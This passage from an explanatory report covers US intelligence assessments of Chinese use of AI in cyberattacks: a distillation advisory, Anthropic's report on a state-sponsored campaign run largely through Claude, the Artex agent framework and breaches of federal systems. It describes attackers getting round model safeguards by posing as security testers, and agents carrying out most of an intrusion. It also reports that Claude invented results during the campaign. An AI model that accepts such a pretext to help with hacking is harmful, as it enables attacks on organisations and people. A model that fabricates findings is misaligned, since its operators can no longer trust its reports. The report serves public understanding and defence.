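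Their treatment of AI changed more. In 2023, the China chapter mentioned AI only under influence operations. In 2024, the agencies said Chinese propagandists were already experimenting with generative AI and the military was researching AI for missile guidance and target recognition. They also said China's intelligence services were improving their AI and data analysis. That could help the services use what hackers steal, as Wray feared, but it is different from using AI to break into networks. Executive Gov (2024) listed AI-created computer viruses among that year's highlights, but the China chapter does not mention them.

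In 2025, the agencies came closest to tying AI to Chinese hacking. They wrote that China's military probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and "enable attack networks". The last phrase could mean attacks on computer networks or networks of machines that carry out attacks. Either way, it was a forecast, and the agencies put it in the section on technology rather than the one on cyber threats. In the technology section, they also accused China of stealing hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property, but didn't say how much of it concerned AI.

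In 2026 officials dropped the forecast. They wrote that AI could influence offensive and defensive cyber operations but did not connect this to China, and the edition's cyber section does not mention AI. ODNI's director, Tulsi Gabbard, went a little further in the opening statement she prepared for the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March, predicting that AI "will likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain" (ODNI, 2026). Her one example was a data-extortion operation in August 2025, which she did not attribute to China.

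The agencies also left out AI-made propaganda, as Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted. A year earlier, they had described pro-China accounts using AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures. This was one of their most concrete examples of Chinese groups using AI against Americans, though it didn't involve hacking.

Critics were more concerned about the 2026 edition's treatment of hacking itself. In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, Montgomery and Yang (2026) praised its general analysis of cyber threats but objected that the agencies hedged on specific ongoing operations. The edition does not mention Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon by name.

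The charge that the agencies understated the threat is only partly fair. They wrote in 2026 that China was still pre-positioning. They also predicted that if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transport. That prediction is more specific than the equivalent warning in 2025, but much milder than the simultaneous failures Easterly had asked Congress to imagine. The agencies also did not use the hacking groups' names consistently. The 2024 China chapter described operations against Guam without calling them Volt Typhoon, and only the 2025 chapter, of the four on China, used both names.

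The agencies gave no reason in the document for leaving the names out. The foreword only offers policymakers more information in a classified setting. OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* defended the edition by arguing that disclosure can inflame tensions and make it harder to watch hackers quietly. That is a weak reason to withhold two names that officials had used publicly for years, though it is a good reason to withhold details of a live operation. China objects even to the general ranking. After the 2025 edition, its embassy in Washington said the United States had long "hyped up" the China threat to preserve its military dominance, according to StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S*.

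### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI made a far more detailed accusation about China and AI. They accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of theft, saying they had been copying the abilities of American models through distillation. In distillation, a company sends many questions to a stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. It does not need to break into the American company or obtain the model itself.

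The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They objected that the Chinese companies had broken the American firms' terms of use and disguised their requests. The companies spread their questions across cloud services and resellers so that no single provider would see the whole pattern, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns* (Edwards, 2026) describes how they also used a grey market in accounts to get around bans on customers in China.

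The agencies say that distillation has collected billions of tokens, or word fragments, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. DeepSeek has said that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion would be less than a tenth of one per cent of that total. But a model can learn far more per word from a leading model's answers than from ordinary web pages. The agencies say that distillation helped Chinese companies narrow the gap with American ones and save on research and computing. The token count alone is not enough to determine how much of their progress came from copying.

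OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to accuse Chinese firms of copying, early in 2026. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called the campaigns "industrial-scale", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The American companies compete with the firms they accuse, which gives them a motive to exaggerate, but they also hold the account records that would reveal copying. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the US government's plan to stop the copying would worry China's AI companies.

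The agencies said the companies had "likely" acted with the Chinese government's awareness. This allegation is weaker than officials' claim that the state backs Volt Typhoon, because a government can know what companies are doing without ordering, paying for or helping with it. Neither Defense One nor Edwards reported a reply from Beijing or the six companies.

The advisory accuses companies building AI products of targeting AI itself, not of using it to attack someone else's network. It is easy to mistake for evidence that Chinese hackers use AI because three agencies known for warnings about hacking issued it, and they traced the campaigns from "initial access" to "exfiltration", the terms they would use for a break-in. Kratsios warned in April that distillation can strip out a model's safeguards, but he meant the safeguards that keep its answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".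 A copied model might one day help a hacker, but to show that it had, investigators would have to find one being used in an intrusion.

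## AI-run intrusions and the breaches of US agencies, 2025–2026

By December 2026, the evidence that Chinese hackers use AI was much stronger than when Wray and Easterly gave their warnings. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model, Claude, to carry out most of a spying campaign. A year later, unnamed US officials told *The New York Times* that China-linked hackers had probably used an AI tool called Artex to break into systems used by the CIA and the FBI. The tool alone is weak evidence of who used it, though the officials may well be right.

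### How an AI agent changes an intrusion

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after each answer, an AI agent works in a loop. The language model chooses a step towards a goal, a connected program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. Automated scanners such as QTFY's QScan already test huge numbers of systems, but they only run checks written in advance. If a check fails in an unexpected way, an agent can read the error message and try something else, while a scanner just records the failure. Agents can therefore take over some of the work between finding an opening and stealing data, work that used to require a skilled person.

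Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The hackers had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got around Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important steps, such as moving from studying a network to breaking in.

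If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle attack five to ten times as many targets, and Wray's 50-to-1 headcount ratio would be an even poorer guide to China's strength. The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check Claude's output, which included passwords that did not work and public information presented as secret discoveries. They got into only a handful of their targets.

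Critics doubted the report. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source AI out of existence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for defenders to check, and that the techniques were ordinary. Beaumont's objection is stronger, because only Anthropic had the full logs and outsiders had to trust its estimate of 80–90%. On the other hand, Anthropic disclosed that the model had made up results, which it had little reason to publicise if it was trying to make the model look fearsome.

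The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify that December, but US intelligence agencies did not mention any link between AI and Chinese hacking in their public 2026 assessment.

### Did later groups let AI run their attacks?

Some hackers have used AI for large parts of their intrusions. In October 2026, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had run a campaign using Artex, an open-source framework of AI agents, with the Chinese model DeepSeek and another commercial model (*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, 2026). The group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents and American semiconductor companies, defence organisations and think tanks, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool*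 (2026). The choice of targets suggests espionage, though the figure counts targets rather than successful break-ins.

Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that Amazon's researchers found several China-linked groups using Artex in sustained operations "with minimal human intervention". One operation stole the keys that customers use to pay for AI models, then used them to fund the search for more keys. Another tried to defeat identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. These two operations look more like crimes for profit than espionage, and China-linked hackers do not necessarily work for the Chinese state.

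Other hackers used AI to look for previously unknown software flaws. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several in a major security product, according to Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026). Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Amazon later said that Chinese hackers had apparently found another unknown flaw with Cairn, a tool similar to Artex, while breaking into universities in Asia.

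The government's own evidence on state hackers shows people doing more of the work. On 8 October 2026, the FBI, CISA, the NSA and agencies from six other countries described hackers linked to the Chinese government and supplied by Integrity Technology Group, the company behind the Flax Typhoon botnet. According to the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), these hackers used automated scanning and botnets alongside hands-on methods. Automated scanning predates AI agents and does not require them. The 2026 research suggests that some China-linked groups now hand most of an intrusion to AI agents while others still rely on skilled operators, as QTFY did.

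### The spread of Artex

A Chinese cybersecurity engineer released Artex on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, according to the FBI, or in August, according to Greig. The two dates may be only a few days apart, because the FBI says that Artex attracted 1,500–2,000 "stars", GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, within ten weeks, and it was removed on 8 October, ten weeks after the end of July. The engineer said that Artex was for authorised security testing and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it.

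By the time he removed it, others had made copies and modified versions, and a commercial edition was available. In early November researchers counted over 1,600 Artex control consoles exposed to the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports a later count of 8,427 consoles seen at any time between June and 24 November; 7,596 of them (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some of the consoles belong to researchers and professional testers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that in an earlier sample of over 1,400 consoles, at least a tenth were running alongside other malicious tools.

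The FBI issued its first alert on Artex on 13 November, and Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces much of the text. The bureau said that "a variety of malicious cyber actors" had used the tool since at least August, and that in some cases they had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. Canadian officials reported similar times, and Microsoft said Artex could do it in minutes against a poorly defended target.

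The FBI gave two examples of the damage. Hackers seeking money stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Others compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the ConnectWise attack, according to Greig, but the FBI did not attribute either case to a country in its description.

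Artex relies on an outside language model. It works with American models, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose inexpensive versions of DeepSeek, which had no visible safeguards when users described the job as security testing. If an American company closes a hacker's account, the hacker can switch models and continue the attack.

People still decide whom to attack. The FBI said that Artex needs little human involvement once someone has set the objective. According to ThreatRoundup's account of the bureau's later notice, people also supervise the runs. Automation reduces the number of people an attack needs and the skill they must have, but there is still a person or organisation behind it for investigators to identify.

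CISA published its own guidance on 30 November. It had responded to "numerous incidents" involving Artex, Cairn and similar tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA would not say how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig's *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026). CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) stressed that hackers were using the same techniques against the same weaknesses as before, only faster and against more targets, which, if true, means the usual fixes for those weaknesses still help.

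The overall number of attacks also seems to have risen. In September Martin wrote that reports of software flaws had reached record levels without a matching rise in cyberattacks. By the end of November, companies that help hacking victims told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. The timing fits the spread of Artex, but the figures do not separate AI-run attacks from other attacks.

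### The breaches of federal systems

On 4 December the *Times* reported that officials had become "more confident" that China-affiliated hackers were behind three recent breaches. One affected an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse publicly available information. Another affected the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a criminal records database that police use across the country. The third, at the Agriculture Department, interrupted online systems for paying farmers. Officials said that AI had probably let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession, according to Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026).

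The next day the FBI published a broader warning about AI-run attacks, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because of an executive order by President Donald Trump, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The FBI said that campaigns since at least October had hit government and law enforcement organisations, among others, but it named no country, hacking group or victim. In November it had written on X of "criminals and state actors", according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026), again without naming a state.

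The public notices and the anonymous briefings are compatible, because the notices cover everyone who uses these tools, while the *Times* story concerns three breaches. No agency had publicly blamed China for those breaches by the evening of 4 December. In November the FBI had said only that it was investigating an apparent breach of the crime database and that the culprit was unclear, according to Faisal's *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* (2026). The bureau is willing to name China, as it did in the October advisory. Its silence about the culprit on 5 December could mean that the investigation was unfinished, or that a notice telling defenders what to look for did not need to name one.

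"More confident" also doesn't specify how confident the officials are; their confidence could have risen only from low to moderate. Some retellings lost this distinction. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reported that officials were "quite confident", and Constantin's headline dropped the word "likely".

### What the tool reveals about the culprit

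The use of Artex in all three attacks is not strong evidence of Chinese involvement, though the *New York Post* treated it as a major sign, according to Inquisitr. Anyone can download the tool, criminals have used it against banks, and Microsoft has reported North Korean state hackers using it too, according to Faisal. A trace of DeepSeek doesn't point to China either, since attackers of any nationality might pick it for its price and lack of safeguards.

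Finding Artex is still evidence of Chinese involvement if China-linked hackers use it more often than other hackers do, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often. Suppose that, before learning which tool the intruders used, an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that China-linked hackers broke into a system. Suppose also that 40% of China-linked intrusions of this kind involve Artex. The table shows what the investigator's estimate should be after finding Artex. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

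| Share of other hackers' intrusions that involve Artex | Change in the odds that China-linked hackers did it | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | 50% |
| 20% | Double | 67% |
| 4% | Ten times higher | 91% |

Nobody has published the real shares, but the spread of copies and the criminal cases make the bottom row hard to believe. The result also depends on the starting probability. In the middle case the odds double, so an investigator who started with a 20% chance of Chinese involvement at the Agriculture Department (odds of 1 to 4) would end with only a 33% chance (odds of 1 to 2).

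Finding Artex in three breaches is not three times as convincing as finding it in one, either, because a single group behind all three would probably use its favourite tool each time, whichever country the group came from.

On 25 November Microsoft said that both state-sponsored and criminal groups had used Artex, including Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that had spied through American telephone companies. This makes Chinese state hackers credible suspects, but it does not show that they broke into the three federal systems. Better evidence would distinguish one group of Artex users from another. SpyCloud, a Texas security firm, gave the *Times* research from a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. Such a server can reveal more than the name of a tool because it may preserve the operators' commands, lists of targets and mistakes.

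The choice of targets slightly supports Chinese involvement, because a system for analysing public information is of more obvious use to a foreign intelligence service than to an extortion gang. But criminals break into government networks too. Faisal links an earlier breach at the FBI, in September, to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion. Chinese involvement is therefore plausible for all three systems, and the case for it is probably strongest for the one used by the CIA. Officials may have secret intelligence that strengthens the case. Even then, the term "China-affiliated" does not establish that the Chinese government ordered the break-ins.

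### How serious were the breaches?

The *Times* said it was unclear how serious the three breaches were, or whether they went beyond the opportunistic probing of earlier campaigns. The CIA system was unclassified. The crime database is potentially more sensitive, but officials had not said publicly what, if anything, the intruders took from it. In mid-November an FBI official told ABC News that Artex appeared to have no connection to several recent failures, including problems on the NSA's internal network and an outage of Microsoft Outlook.

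Trump played down the disruptions. "It's life," he said in November, and before a summit with President Xi Jinping he said that the two countries spy on each other. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, described the *Times* report as "a call to action" and urged the administration to rebuild CISA after its job cuts, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The FBI had already begun Countershift, a 90-day campaign against AI-driven attacks.

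Speed has drawbacks for the attacker. Joe Lin, whose company Twenty builds hacking tools for the US side, said that Artex users were "trading off on stealth" and on depth. Zorz made the same point in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). The FBI agreed that Artex generates a lot of conspicuous traffic, but warned that attackers may finish before defenders can organise a response. It therefore wants organisations to let software automatically cut off stolen accounts and isolate infected machines, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards.

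This makes Artex better suited to quick theft than to Volt Typhoon's patient pre-positioning. But Microsoft warned that Artex can obtain lasting access as well as administrator rights, so a noisy break-in could also give a patient operator a way back in. Defenders who stop the burst of traffic still have to check what the intruders left behind.

### China's response and its own warning

The Chinese embassy in Washington told the *Times* that Beijing opposes spreading disinformation for political purposes and using cybersecurity "to smear China". Its spokesman also called for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity. The statement resembled China's usual denial, and IANS does not report that the embassy offered another explanation for the three breaches.

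China had issued its own warning about AI in September. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote in the journal of China's internet regulator that some countries and organisations could now find flaws in bulk, link them into a path of attack and complete complex hacking tasks. He argued that this threatened China's critical infrastructure by making attacks cheaper and less dependent on skill.

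Two months later the FBI said much the same about Artex. Unlike the officials who briefed the *Times*, Chen described what the models could do and did not accuse anyone of using them against China. He also did not discuss China's own use of AI in hacking.
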